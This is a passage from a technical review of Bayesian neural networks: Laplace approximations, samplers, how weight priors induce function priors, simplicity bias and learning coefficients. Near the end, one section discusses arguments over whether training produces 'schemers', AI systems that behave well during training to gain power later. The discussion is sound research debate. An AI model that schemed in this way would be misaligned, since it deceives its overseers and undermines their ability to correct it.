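Sampled Laplace thus misses the observation by about five noise standard deviations on average. The error also depends on which equivalent setting the Gaussian is centred on. If it were centred on (1, 4), which fits equally well, the mean slope would be 3.76. Roy and colleagues note more generally that equivalent settings get different covariances, so the approximation depends on where the optimiser stops.

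Swapping neurons contributes little to this problem, because the resulting copies are usually too far apart for a Gaussian centred on one to reach another. Deng and colleagues similarly note that the local rank of the derivative matrix reflects scaling but not permutations.

Roy and colleagues tested their explanation on a small network trained on MNIST by varying the number of examples used to compute the Gaussian. With more examples, fewer directions satisfy $Jv = 0$, and sampled Laplace fitted the training data better, as the explanation predicts.

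### A sampler that follows the curves

Their remedy keeps the real network and replaces the single Gaussian draw with many small random steps. At each step, the sampler recomputes the directions in which the training outputs change most and moves only in those, taking shorter steps in directions that affect the outputs more. In the two-weight network, the function-changing direction at $(w_1, w_2)$ is $(w_2, w_1)$. Starting at (1, 4) with tiny steps, the sampler therefore moves along the curve $w_2^2 - w_1^2 = 15$, which crosses each hyperbola of equivalent settings once. It changes the slope without drifting off along a tangent. Linearised Laplace corresponds to taking a single step of this process.

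Roy and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST and FashionMNIST, using a network with 44,000 weights, and on CIFAR-10, using one with 272,378. The table gives test accuracy. An appendix gives the figures for the plain trained network.

| Data set | Sampled Laplace | Linearised Laplace | Diffusion sampler | Plain trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14.6% | 92.6% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| FashionMNIST | 9.8% | 86.2% | 90.6% | 90.4% |
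| CIFAR-10 | 71.7% | 86.3% | 90.5% | 91.3% |

Random guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so sampled Laplace made no useful predictions on FashionMNIST. It did better on CIFAR-10 because Roy and colleagues had to use a narrow prior, which keeps the samples close to the trained weights. They tuned the prior's width for sampled Laplace and used the same width for the other two methods, so linearised Laplace might do better with its own tuning. The appendix gives a lower figure for the diffusion sampler on CIFAR-10, 88.9%.

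People use Bayesian methods mainly to learn when a prediction is unreliable, but the plain network did slightly better than the Bayesian methods on one test of this. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the probability of being more confident about a random CIFAR-10 image than about a random CIFAR-100 image was 0.85 with the diffusion sampler, 0.84 with linearised Laplace and 0.87 with the plain network. The experiments support the explanation of why sampled Laplace fails, but they do not show that repairing it is worth the effort.

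The theorems also require at least as many weights as training outputs, and the benchmark networks do not meet this condition. The standard CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images with ten outputs each, so there are 500,000 outputs for 272,378 weights, and the mismatch on MNIST is larger. The explanation can still hold approximately, because a few directions in weight space account for most of the change in the outputs and the data barely constrain the others.

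Finding those directions takes a lot of time and memory. The Lanczos algorithm, a standard method for finding a large matrix's leading directions, takes time proportional to $pk^2$ and memory proportional to $pk$ for $p$ weights and $k$ iterations. Roy and colleagues used 5,000 iterations on CIFAR-10, which means storing about 1.4 billion numbers, and ran them on Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. The sampler repeats the computation at every step of each of its 20 samples. For a language model with 7 billion weights, the same number of iterations would require storing 35 trillion numbers.

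Søren Hauberg, who co-wrote the paper, told a PhD school at the Technical University of Denmark in August 2026 that this kind of diffusion builds better models but takes too much computation to be worth it. He presented a method that needs less computation. It draws a Gaussian sample and keeps only the part that leaves the training predictions unchanged to first order, so the sampled models' predictions differ mainly on unfamiliar inputs. On an image classifier with 28 million weights, the method improved the detection of unfamiliar images. Even so, he told the students that the problem is hard and that "we currently do not recommend our own stuff". He considers the ordinary Laplace approximation fine for models with few symmetries.

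### Sampling without a Gaussian

Langevin sampling does not assume any shape for the posterior. It repeatedly moves the weights a small step uphill on the log posterior density and adds random noise:

$$w \;\leftarrow\; w + \epsilon\, \nabla \log p(w \mid \text{data}) + \sqrt{2\epsilon}\; z , \qquad z \sim \mathcal N(0, I) .$$

With small enough steps, the share of time a sampler spends in any region approaches that region's posterior probability. Reparametrising the weights changes the sampler's path, as it does for gradient descent, but not this long-run distribution, provided the density is converted with the Jacobian factor.

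Weight symmetry still seems to pose a problem, since a sampler cannot visit all $10^{474}$ equivalent copies of a weight setting. Some researchers have therefore proposed approximating the posterior over functions directly. In a 2022 workshop note, *On Equivalences between Weight and Function-Space Langevin Dynamics*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues argue that Langevin sampling over weights already does this for many models.

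Their simplest case is a model whose outputs are linear in its weights. The weights split into a part that determines the function and a part that has no effect on it. The gradient of the likelihood acts only on the first part, and with a standard Gaussian prior the second part moves independently. The function therefore moves exactly as it would without the redundant weights, so adding more of them does not slow the sampling of functions.

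In a second example, exchanging neurons leaves the function unchanged. The model is $f(x) = \sum_i \sin(\theta_i x)$ with positive weights $\theta_i$, so (1, 3) and (3, 1) give the same function. Suppose a sampler starts with $\theta_1 < \theta_2$ and crosses into the region where $\theta_1 > \theta_2$. If we swap the two weights everywhere after the crossing, the functions along the path stay the same, and the path never leaves the first region, where each function appears only once. The sampler therefore does not need to visit the other copies of this region, because they contain no additional functions.

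Wang and colleagues proved this equivalence under technical conditions, for a model much simpler than a real network because only its first layer is trainable. They also ran simulations with ordinary networks of two or three layers and 20 to 500 neurons per layer, on a regression problem with at most seven training points. The distribution of functions settled at about the same rate at every width. This is encouraging but covers only tiny data sets, and a sampler that uses the full gradient has to process every training example at each step.

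Laurent and colleagues found that samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a relative of Langevin sampling that uses momentum, gave different distributions to neurons in the same layer, although the exact posterior gives them the same one. The sampler had not covered all the reordered copies evenly. By this result, its predictions would still be correct if it had covered every function in the right proportions.

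Wang and colleagues warn that the equivalence does not hold for every method that works with weights. Some methods represent the posterior by a set of networks, called particles, that spread out by repelling one another in weight space. In one of their examples, the model depends only on the fractional part of each weight, so 0.3, 1.3 and 1,000,000.3 all give the same function. If the particles sit at widely separated copies of the most probable function, the repulsion between them vanishes and the gradient is zero, so the particles stop moving. The method then makes the same predictions as one model, with no uncertainty, however many particles it uses.

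## What does a prior over weights say about functions?

A network's weights determine the function it computes, so a prior over weights is also a prior over functions. The prior over functions can be very uneven even when the prior over weights is flat, because some functions correspond to many more weight settings than others.

### Flat weights, uneven slopes

The *induced function prior* is the probability distribution over functions that results from drawing a network's weights from their prior. When the functions form a finite list, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, write it as

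$$P(f) \;=\; \int \mathbb{1}\big[\mathcal M(w) = f\big]\; p(w)\, dw ,$$

where $p(w)$ is the prior over weights, $\mathcal M$ takes a weight setting to the function it computes, and the bracket counts 1 if that function is $f$ and 0 if not.

Consider straight lines through the origin, $f(x) = s\,x$. If the slope $s$ is itself the only weight and has a flat prior on [−1, 1], the chance that it lies within 0.1 of zero is 10%. Now let the slope be a product of two weights, $s = w_1 w_2$, each with its own flat prior on [−1, 1]. The family still contains exactly the same lines. If $w_1$ is smaller than 0.1 in size, the product is certain to be within 0.1 of zero. Otherwise $w_2$ has to be smaller than $0.1/|w_1|$. Adding up the cases gives

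$$0.1 + \int_{0.1}^{1} \frac{0.1}{u}\, du \;=\; 0.1\,(1 + \ln 10) \;\approx\; 0.33 .$$

Steep lines become rare at the same time, and each further factor makes the prior more lopsided.

| Number of weights multiplied together | Slope within 0.1 of zero | Slope steeper than 0.9 either way | Average slope, if the data show only that it is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.5% | 0.25 |
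| 3 | 60% | 0.02% | 0.125 |

All three priors are flat over the weights, but the model averages in the last column differ by a factor of four. The differences shrink with more data. For example, if the data restrict the slope to between 0.4 and 0.5, the average is 0.450 with one weight and 0.448 with two.

The two models give different averages because their flat priors are different measures over the same lines. Reparametrisation does not cause this difference, since going from one slope to two weights is not a one-to-one relabelling. The flat prior on two weights gives the slope a density of $\tfrac12 \ln(1/|s|)$, which is infinite at zero. Using that density as the prior in the one-weight model would give the same averages as the two-weight model.

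### What random networks compute

A single artificial neuron can be small enough that we can list every weight setting and the function it computes. Suppose the neuron takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b$ is above zero and 0 otherwise. If each of $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, there are 27 settings. The neuron can compute 13 of the 16 functions from two binary inputs to one binary output. Twelve settings output 0 for every input, four output 1 for every input, and the other 11 settings each compute a different function.

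Suppose we have seen the outputs for every input except $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, and all three were 0. Two functions fit, "always 0" and "1 only when both inputs are 1". A prior that is flat over functions gives each a probability of 1/2. Under this prior, we can never learn anything about untried inputs from the data, because for every function that fits and outputs 0 on an untried input, another fits and outputs 1. Twelve weight settings give the first function and one gives the second, so under the induced prior the probability of a 1 is only 1/13. This figure depends on the prior over weights, and is 1/5 if $w_1$ and $w_2$ can only be −1 or 1.

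Researchers call the tendency of randomly drawn networks to compute simple functions *simplicity bias*. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) recounts its history. In 2019 Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues reported that some functions are orders of magnitude more probable than others, and that a function's probability falls roughly exponentially with the length of its description. In 2024 Damien Teney and colleagues found that an overwhelming share of weight space corresponds to functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often low.

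Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic, since a function with a large prior probability must have a short description. Probabilities add up to one, so at most $2^k$ functions can have a probability of $2^{-k}$ or more. Once we have described the network and its prior, we can identify each of these functions by its place in a list, which takes about $k$ bits. But a function with a short description need not have a large prior probability, because a few lines of code that run for a very long time may describe a function that no network of the given size can compute.

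In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) changed the prior over functions by moving networks between an ordered regime and a chaotic one, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. For functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, they accurately predicted what trained networks learn by multiplying the prior by an approximate likelihood. The number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, and they found that the bias towards simple functions exactly counteracts this growth. According to Pakman and colleagues, the chaotic regime weakened the bias and the networks generalised worse.

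### Volume and prediction error

A flat prior on a box of weight settings gives each region of the box a probability equal to its share of the volume. Under a Gaussian prior, the probability is a weighted volume in which settings near zero count for more. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, recommend the Gaussian version because plain volumes can be infinite. In a collection of handwritten digits, for example, some pixels are never used, so the weights attached to them can take any value without changing the outputs.

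They estimated this probability for Pythia 31M, a small language model. They counted any weights in the neighbourhood of the trained ones whose outputs differ from the trained model's by less than 0.01 nats of Kullback–Leibler divergence on average. The estimated chance of drawing such weights from the initialisation distribution was about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$, a negative log probability of about 1.2 billion bits. The true chance may be considerably higher, because their method measures how far the weights can move in random directions before the outputs change too much, and random directions nearly always miss the few long ones that contain most of the volume. They reduced this error by sampling flatter directions more often.

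Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, proves that volume limits prediction error. Suppose a Bayesian predicts a series of yes-or-no labels $y_n$ from inputs $x_n$, averaging over all weight settings in a box of volume $V$ and updating after each label. Score each prediction by its loss in bits, minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the label that occurred. Now pick any single setting $w^*$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and let $V_\varepsilon$ be the volume of settings whose log-probabilities stay within $\varepsilon$ bits of those of $w^*$ on every possible input. After $N$ labels,

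$$\text{loss of the average} \;\le\; \text{loss of } w^* \;+\; \log_2 \frac{V}{V_\varepsilon} \;+\; N\varepsilon .$$

The proof takes three steps. Because the Bayesian updates after each label, the probabilities given to the successive labels multiply to the marginal likelihood. Every setting in the box contributes a non-negative amount to it, so leaving out all those outside the set of near-matches can only lower it. Inside that set, each label's probability is at least $2^{-\varepsilon}$ times the probability that $w^*$ gives it, and therefore

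$$\frac1V \int \prod_{n} f(y_n \mid x_n, w)\, dw \;\ge\; \frac{V_\varepsilon}{V}\; 2^{-N\varepsilon} \prod_n f(y_n \mid x_n, w^*) .$$

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives the bound.

The coin example shows how tight the bound is. Suppose 400 tosses give 300 heads, and $w^*$ is the coin with $p = 3/4$. Its loss is 324.5 bits. The bound is tightest at a tolerance of about 0.0036 bits per toss, and with a flat prior on $p$ the coins within that tolerance occupy 1/800 of the range. The Bayesian average's loss is then at most 11.1 bits more than that of $w^*$, with 9.6 bits from the volume and 1.4 from the tolerance. The actual excess is 4.2 bits, or about a hundredth of a bit per toss.

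Since $V_\varepsilon/V$ is a prior probability, reparametrising does not change the bound if the prior is converted to the new parameters. Bushnaq derives the bound for a flat prior but notes that the same steps work for a Gaussian prior.

The proof makes no assumption about where the inputs come from, so the bound holds even if they switch from outdoor photographs to indoor ones halfway through. Ordinary guarantees require new inputs to resemble the training inputs. However, the bound limits only the total loss, so the Bayesian average could still incur all the extra bits of loss that the bound allows just after the switch. The bound also helps only if some setting with a large volume predicts well on both kinds of input, and it applies to the exact average over all settings, which nobody computes for a large network.

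### How close is this to Solomonoff's prior?

Bushnaq modelled the bound on one for Solomonoff induction, which averages over programs using the universal prior. The term for matching a good program is its description length in bits in the Solomonoff bound and $\log_2(V/V_\varepsilon)$ in Bushnaq's. The analogy extends to the priors if we start from a flat prior over all strings of $T$ bits and run each string as a program. A program that needs only $C$ bits leaves the other $T - C$ free, so a share $2^{-C}$ of all strings runs it. The flat prior over strings thus favours short programs for the same reason that a flat prior over weights favours functions with many idle weights.

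Solomonoff induction cannot be computed, so Bushnaq also limits the programs' memory and running time. The average's total prediction error is then at most about that of the best program within the limits, plus that program's length. As with the universal prior, switching to another universal computer adds a constant to this bound, but here the programs also need some extra memory and time.

Two unproved conjectures would relate induction over limited programs to induction over network weights. The first is that an average over limited programs predicts nearly as well as any given network, with an extra loss equal to the length of a description of the network's architecture. Bushnaq guesses that something like this is true, since a computer can simulate a network to any precision. The second is that an average over a network's weights predicts nearly as well as any given limited program,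 with an extra loss for specifying the computer inside the network. Bushnaq thinks this is false in general, because the proof defines networks loosely enough to include polynomials, and a flat prior over polynomial coefficients is unlikely to behave like a prior over programs.

The second conjecture might hold for architectures that can imitate a computer, such as transformers that write out intermediate steps. Bushnaq tried to prove this case but had difficulty with the unused weights. Unless the computation works whatever values these weights take, they have to be constrained, which reduces the volume of weight settings that implement the program. Each attempt ended with the program's length multiplied by a factor greater than one, which is a large loss because the length appears in an exponent.

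*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that minimising the weight norm is already a very strong prior for algorithmic simplicity. This argument concerns the smallest weights that compute a function, which matter for weight decay, and is less informative about the volume of weights that compute it.

### The learning coefficient

*Singular learning theory*, which the Japanese statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks, studies how fast the volume of good settings shrinks as we demand more accuracy. Let $K(w)$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model with weights $w$, averaged over the training distribution, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the prior probability that $K(w)$ is below $\varepsilon$. For small $\varepsilon$,

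$$V(\varepsilon) \;\approx\; c\;\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log \tfrac1\varepsilon\big)^{m-1} .$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number $m$, called the multiplicity, adds a slower correction. If every direction in weight space changes the predictions, $\lambda$ is half the number of weights, and redundant directions make it smaller.

With $N$ examples the relevant accuracy is about $1/N$, so the number of bits needed for learning grows as $\lambda \log_2 N$. For ordinary models this is the $\tfrac{d}{2}\log n$ term in Hutter's penalty for not knowing the true model in advance.

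We can compute $\lambda$ for the lines. Suppose the input is always 1 and each observation has Gaussian noise of variance 1. If the true slope is $s_0$, then $K = \tfrac12 (s - s_0)^2$, which is below $\varepsilon$ when the slope $s$ is within $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ of $s_0$.

| Model | True slope | $V(\varepsilon)$ for small $\varepsilon$ | $\lambda$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ flat | 0 or 0.5 | $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ | 1/2 | 1 |
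| $s = w_1 w_2$, both flat | 0.5 | $0.69\,\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ | 1/2 | 1 |
| $s = w_1 w_2$, both flat | 0 | $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}\,\big(1 + \tfrac12 \ln\tfrac{1}{2\varepsilon}\big)$ | 1/2 | 2 |

The product has $\lambda = 1/2$, instead of the $\lambda = 1$ of a model in which both weights matter, because only one combination of its weights affects the line. With 1,000 examples, the penalty is therefore about 5 bits instead of 10. When the true slope is zero, the near-perfect settings form a cross because either weight can be close to zero, and this accounts for the logarithm. The two-weight model has 5.6 times the prior probability of the one-weight model for slopes within 0.01 of zero, and 7.9 times for slopes within 0.001.

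Reparametrisation does not change $\lambda$. Converting the prior with its Jacobian factor leaves $V(\varepsilon)$ itself the same, because it is still the probability of the same set of models. Declaring the prior flat again in the new parameters is a mistake, but it also preserves $\lambda$ if the reparametrisation and its inverse are both smooth. The Jacobian factor near the good settings then lies between two positive constants, so the new volume lies between fixed multiples of the old one. This can change $c$ but not the power of $\varepsilon$.

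The inverse has to be smooth as well. If the true slope is zero and we write $s = v^3$ with a prior flat in $v$, then $K < \varepsilon$ when $|v| < (2\varepsilon)^{1/6}$, and $\lambda$ drops to 1/6. The Jacobian factor is zero at $v = 0$, so no positive constant bounds it from below.

Bushnaq's volume is stricter than $V(\varepsilon)$ because it requires a close match on every input instead of on average. Whether it also shrinks as a power of $\varepsilon$ in real networks is an open question. Scherlis and Belrose use an average match to the trained model's outputs, and their volume estimates for Pythia shrank as a power of $\varepsilon$ with an exponent of about half the number of weights. Direct estimates of the learning coefficient in real networks are lower. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that the difference comes from measuring closeness to the trained model instead of training loss, or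 from the Gaussian prior, which cuts off flat directions.

### Does gradient descent follow the prior?

Everything so far concerns Bayesian inference, but engineers train networks by gradient descent. In 2020 Mingard and colleagues asked how far the two differ. They fixed a training set and a test set with two classes, trained between 10,000 and a million networks from random starts until each fitted the training set perfectly, and recorded how each labelled the test set. They then compared the frequency of each labelling, which estimates how likely training is to find that function, with the function's Bayesian posterior probability. For functions that fit the training set perfectly, this posterior is proportional to the induced prior. They computed it using an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

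The two probabilities agreed closely across several architectures, data sets and optimisers, including Adam. Among the functions that fit the training data, the Bayesian probabilities varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training nearly always found one of the tiny fraction of functions with the highest probabilities. They concluded that the bias of gradient descent is a second-order effect, sensitive to settings such as the batch size and the learning rate.

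Around 2022 Chiang and colleagues proposed the *volume hypothesis*, that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy far more volume. The simplest test is to draw weights at random until a network fits the data. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) measured the volumes directly for a small network separating two-dimensional points that lie on spirals. Among the settings that fit perfectly, those with the most volume had very high test accuracy, and this accuracy rose with depth.

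Later results conflicted. According to Pakman and colleagues, Peleg and Hein found in 2024 that randomly drawn networks generalised worse than networks trained by gradient descent, in tests with two classes and at most 32 training examples. Yang and colleagues (2026) used methods from molecular dynamics to estimate volumes on larger training sets. In many models, the typical network that fit the training data perfectly did at least as well as one trained with a carefully tuned optimiser. In one of their examples, this advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

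Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the conflict. They studied networks whose weights can only be −1 or 1, so volume is the number of weight settings. The basic network has about 76,000 weights. They used an algorithm from statistical physics to estimate how many of the settings that fit all the training images reach each level of test accuracy. The table compares the most common accuracy among these settings with the accuracy gradient descent reaches, for the basic network on ten-class problems.

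| Training images | Handwritten digits: typical perfect fit | Handwritten digits: gradient descent | Clothing: typical perfect fit | Clothing: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap in accuracy shrank as the training set grew, from 30 points to 13.5 on digits and from 27 to 9 on clothing. They read this as a gradual shift from the optimiser's bias to the architecture's. The error rates fit this reading only on clothing, where the typical network that fit the training images perfectly made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 1.4 times as many with 600. On digits the ratio rose from 1.7 to 2.2. The optimiser still contributed a good deal with 600 images. The networks were also far from modern ones in size and kind of weight.

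Other tests measure the volume around networks that generalise badly. Researchers can make such networks by rewarding failure on a held-out set during training, which they call poisoning. Scherlis and Belrose poisoned an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, and it ended with a smaller volume than its unpoisoned counterpart. Its volume was larger for much of training and fell below the counterpart's only around step 30,000, when their validation losses also diverged.

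Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, say that similar results make the volume hypothesis plausible. But they note that measuring the volume around single networks does not show which kind of minimum takes up the most volume in total, because many small minima of one kind can together take up more than a few large ones of another.

*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) instead compares how well networks retain a task after memorising additional noisy data. The task was modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders. The networks either came from the region of weight space with the most volume or were trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Both kinds had generalised. After memorising the noisy data, the networks from the large region kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the AdamW networks fell to about 75%.

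If simple functions are favoured because they occupy more volume in weight space, an optimiser that ignores the uneven map from weights to functions should lose this benefit. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that this is why Adam often generalises worse than plain gradient descent, and that the natural gradient, which is invariant under reparametrisation for small steps, would generalise quite badly. They did not test this, and the 2020 experiments count somewhat against it, since Adam also found functions roughly in proportion to their posterior probability.

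*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a philosophical critique, objects to the use of simplicity in such explanations. Classical learning theory defines simplicity for whole classes of models and proves that it leads to generalisation, whereas the newer accounts define it for individual models and offer no such proof. Bushnaq's bound does connect the volume around one setting of the weights to prediction error, but only for the exact Bayesian average and only where a large volume of good predictors exists, which depends on the task. The critique also reports an argument that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks is close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to learning from tabular data.

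### Counting functions, weights or programs

A dispute about what training will produce depended on which measure to use. In a report on "schemers", AI systems that behave well during training in order to gain power later, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined a counting argument. According to this argument, a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, whereas a schemer could behave well with almost any goal. In this sense there are more possible schemers, so training seems likely to produce one.

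*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, AI Optimists, 2024) answers with a parody. Networks must compute fairly specific functions to generalise, but can do anything on unseen inputs if they merely memorise, so by the same reasoning training should produce memorisers. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions get all the training problems right. Roughly one in $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$ of these functions also gets at least half of the remaining problems right, yet real networks learn to add.

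Poisoning shows that networks can compute the bad functions. Poisoned networks fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on a held-out set, and they often lie close in weight space to the networks that training finds. Belrose and Pope therefore blame the principle of indifference, which gives different answers for different ways of dividing up the possibilities. They reject it in general, and add that even someone who keeps it for quantities that explain others has no reason to apply it to goals, which they see as summaries of behaviour rather than separate parts of a network.

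In the discussion under the essay, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the parody should count the algorithms that compute functions, not the functions themselves. Many programs memorise a set of points on a line, but he argued that more programs draw the line, because a short program leaves room for any amount of idle code. Counting algorithms therefore predicts generalisation. Similarly, for the single neuron, counting functions gave even odds on the untried input, while counting weight settings gave twelve to one for the simpler function.

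This reply puts the case for scheming in a better form. Counting programs is then the same as preferring simple ones, as another commenter put it. A short specification might leave a system's goal to be set by random bits. If every such goal led the system to behave well in training, the data would not favour any of them over the others, and few would be goals that people want.

The argument is weakest at the step from programs to trained networks. That form of the argument assumes a separate slot for the goal. Belrose and Pope reply that networks trained as a whole usually perform better than ones assembled from reusable modules, so training is unlikely to produce such a slot. A later reviewer asked what counting still contributes once simplicity sets the weights. The reviewer also cited a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, because the coin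 was always on the right. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes corrected this, although countless other wrong rules would also have fitted those episodes.

Belrose and Pope seem right that a flat count of functions is no evidence about training. But the failure of that count isn't enough to support their own estimate that the chance of spontaneous scheming is perhaps 0.1% or less. They also rely on claims about the biases of networks, such as a preference for functions whose outputs change little as the inputs change. Hubinger's version depends on the prior probability of schemers among the weight settings that do well in training, and on any bias the optimiser adds. Hubinger said that nobody understands the weight space of real networks well enough to make that count.

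*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) reopened the question with Bertrand's paradox, in which the chance that a random chord of a circle is long depends on how the chord is drawn. Its author accepts that counts give some evidence, but thinks the evidence weakens the further the count is from how engineers train AI systems. One critic answered that friendly goals are a tiny share of almost any space of possible goals, unless somebody builds in very specific information. The author countered that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution readily selects for legs.

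## How should a prior for a neural network be chosen?

Bayesian averaging over neural networks requires deciding how probable each set of functions is before seeing the data. Almost everyone does this indirectly by choosing a prior over the weights, usually an independent Gaussian for each one. Some researchers use distributions with heavier tails, or tune the prior over the weights until the network produces suitable functions. Others put the prior directly on the functions, or derive it from the Fisher information. All these methods leave the analyst something to choose, and that choice is often easy to miss.

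### One Gaussian, two widths

Take a network with one input, one hidden layer of $M$ ReLU neurons and no added constants,

$$f(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\, \mathrm{ReLU}(u_m x) ,$$

and give every weight an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. At $x = 1$ each neuron contributes $v_m\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_m)$, which has variance 1/2 because the ReLU discards the negative half of the values of $u_m$. The variances add, so the output's standard deviation is $\sqrt{M/2}$. That is about 7 with 100 neurons and 71 with 10,000.

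Suppose the output is the log-odds of a yes-or-no classifier. At width 100, about half the networks drawn from the prior give one of the two answers a probability above 99% at $x = 1$. At width 10,000, about 95% do. An analyst who adds neurons to make the model more flexible therefore also unintentionally makes its prior predictions more confident.

Radford Neal's remedy in the 1990s was to make the standard deviation of the outgoing weights proportional to $1/\sqrt{M}$, which keeps the output's standard deviation at 0.71 at every width. By the central limit theorem, the outputs at any finite set of inputs also approach a joint Gaussian distribution as $M$ grows. A distribution over functions with this property is a *Gaussian process*, and its *kernel* gives the covariance of the function's values at any two inputs. For the small network above, the limit is a line bent at the origin, whose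 slopes on the two sides are independent Gaussians with variance 1/2. Deep networks also have Gaussian-process limits. Hron, Bahri and colleagues proved in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* (2020) that the exact posterior over functions converges along with the prior.

The factor $1/\sqrt{M}$ can go into the prior, or into the network's formula with standard normal weights. Hron, Novak and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Bayesian neural networks have a simple weight posterior*, point out that both versions give the same distribution over functions. Switching between them reparametrises the weights and converts the prior to match, so the Bayesian model average stays the same. Gradient descent changes, because with the same learning rate a step in the rescaled weights moves the original weights only $1/M$ as far.

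The same paper uses a second reparametrisation to speed up sampling. Given the other layers, the last layer's weights have a Gaussian posterior with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Subtracting $\mu$ and multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ turns this into a standard normal, with Jacobian factor $\sqrt{\det\Sigma}$. In the new parametrisation, the posterior over all the weights approaches the prior as the layers widen, which makes it easy to sample. The sampler produced up to 50 times as many effectively independent samples as it did in the original parametrisation. For a residual network, a tenfold gain required a last layer with about as many units as there were observations.

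The theorem also implies a drawback of the limit. With a fixed data set and ever wider layers, the weights below the last layer keep their prior distribution, so the data only adjust the last layer. The architecture and the prior variances therefore fix the kernel before any data arrive.

Neal's scaling determines how the prior should change with width but not its overall scale. Coulson and Wells (2026), in *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks*, show that fixing this scale in advance can make estimates less accurate. They treat a ReLU network's $p$ outputs at one input as unknown quantities, each measured once with noise of variance 1. Using the measurements themselves as the estimates gives an expected squared error of $p$, whatever the true values. For three or more outputs, they prove that the Bayesian estimate under a fixed-scale prior has a larger expected error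 for some true values.

The estimate shrinks large signals too much. With no hidden layers and a prior variance of 1, it halves every measurement, so its error is about 5 when the true value is 10. Adding hidden layers gives the prior heavier tails, but not heavy enough to fix the problem. Coulson and Wells fix it for five or more outputs by placing a suitable prior on the output variance.

### What the prior does with redundant weights

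Large networks have many more weights than their functions need. In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026) studied how a Gaussian prior distributes probability among weight settings that give the same function. Their starting example is a line whose slope is a sum of $M$ products, $\beta = \sum_m w_{1,m} w_{2,m}$. If the data fix $\beta$, each product averages $\beta/M$ by symmetry. As $M$ grows, the data constrain any single pair of weights less, and each weight's posterior distribution becomes more like its prior. Kobialka and colleagues call this *prior conformity*.

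In a ReLU network, one neuron can be split into several copies. Copy $m$ has the original neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, all multiplied by $\sqrt{\rho_m}$, where the shares $\rho_m$ add up to 1. It contributes a fraction $\rho_m$ of the original output and of the original sum of squared weights, so every split computes the same function and has the same Gaussian prior density. Near the smallest weights that fit the data, the shares follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution. For two copies, every split is equally likely if there is one input, but with 99 inputs each copy's share is 50%, give or take 5 percentage points.

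The prior also balances the layers. Let $W_l$ contain the $d_l$ weights of layer $l$, let $L$ be the negative log-likelihood, and let every weight have prior variance $\tau^2$. In a ReLU network without constants, multiplying any one layer by a positive number has the same effect on the output, so the sum of $w\,\partial L/\partial w$ over a layer's weights is the same for every layer. Integration by parts shows that, under the posterior,

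$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{w \in W_l} w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\Big] + \frac{\mathbb{E}\|W_l\|^2}{\tau^2} = d_l .$$

Subtracting the equations for neighbouring layers gives

$$\mathbb{E}\|W_l\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\|W_{l+1}\|^2 = \tau^2 (d_l - d_{l+1}) .$$

Two layers with equally many weights thus have the same expected sum of squares, whatever the data.

Kobialka and colleagues checked these results with up to 10 million posterior samples on small problems. In larger networks, the distributions of individual weights were smoother and closer to the prior, and a measure of predictive quality levelled off after 10 to 20 sampling runs. The weights were still correlated in intricate ways, so the data had influenced them. Weights in the first and last layers departed from the prior, as expected in a network with added constants.

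Kobialka and colleagues write in a conference talk summary that the prior determines how the posterior spreads along directions in which the likelihood is flat. Where those directions are exact weight symmetries, the spread does not affect predictions. A prior fully invariant to the scaling symmetry would be proportional to $1/|w_1 w_2|$ for each pair of weights that can be rescaled without changing their product. Its integral is infinite. When the slope is the single product $w_1 w_2$, the integral diverges at a slope of zero, and no finite amount of noisy data can remove the divergence.

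### Heavy tails and sparse weights

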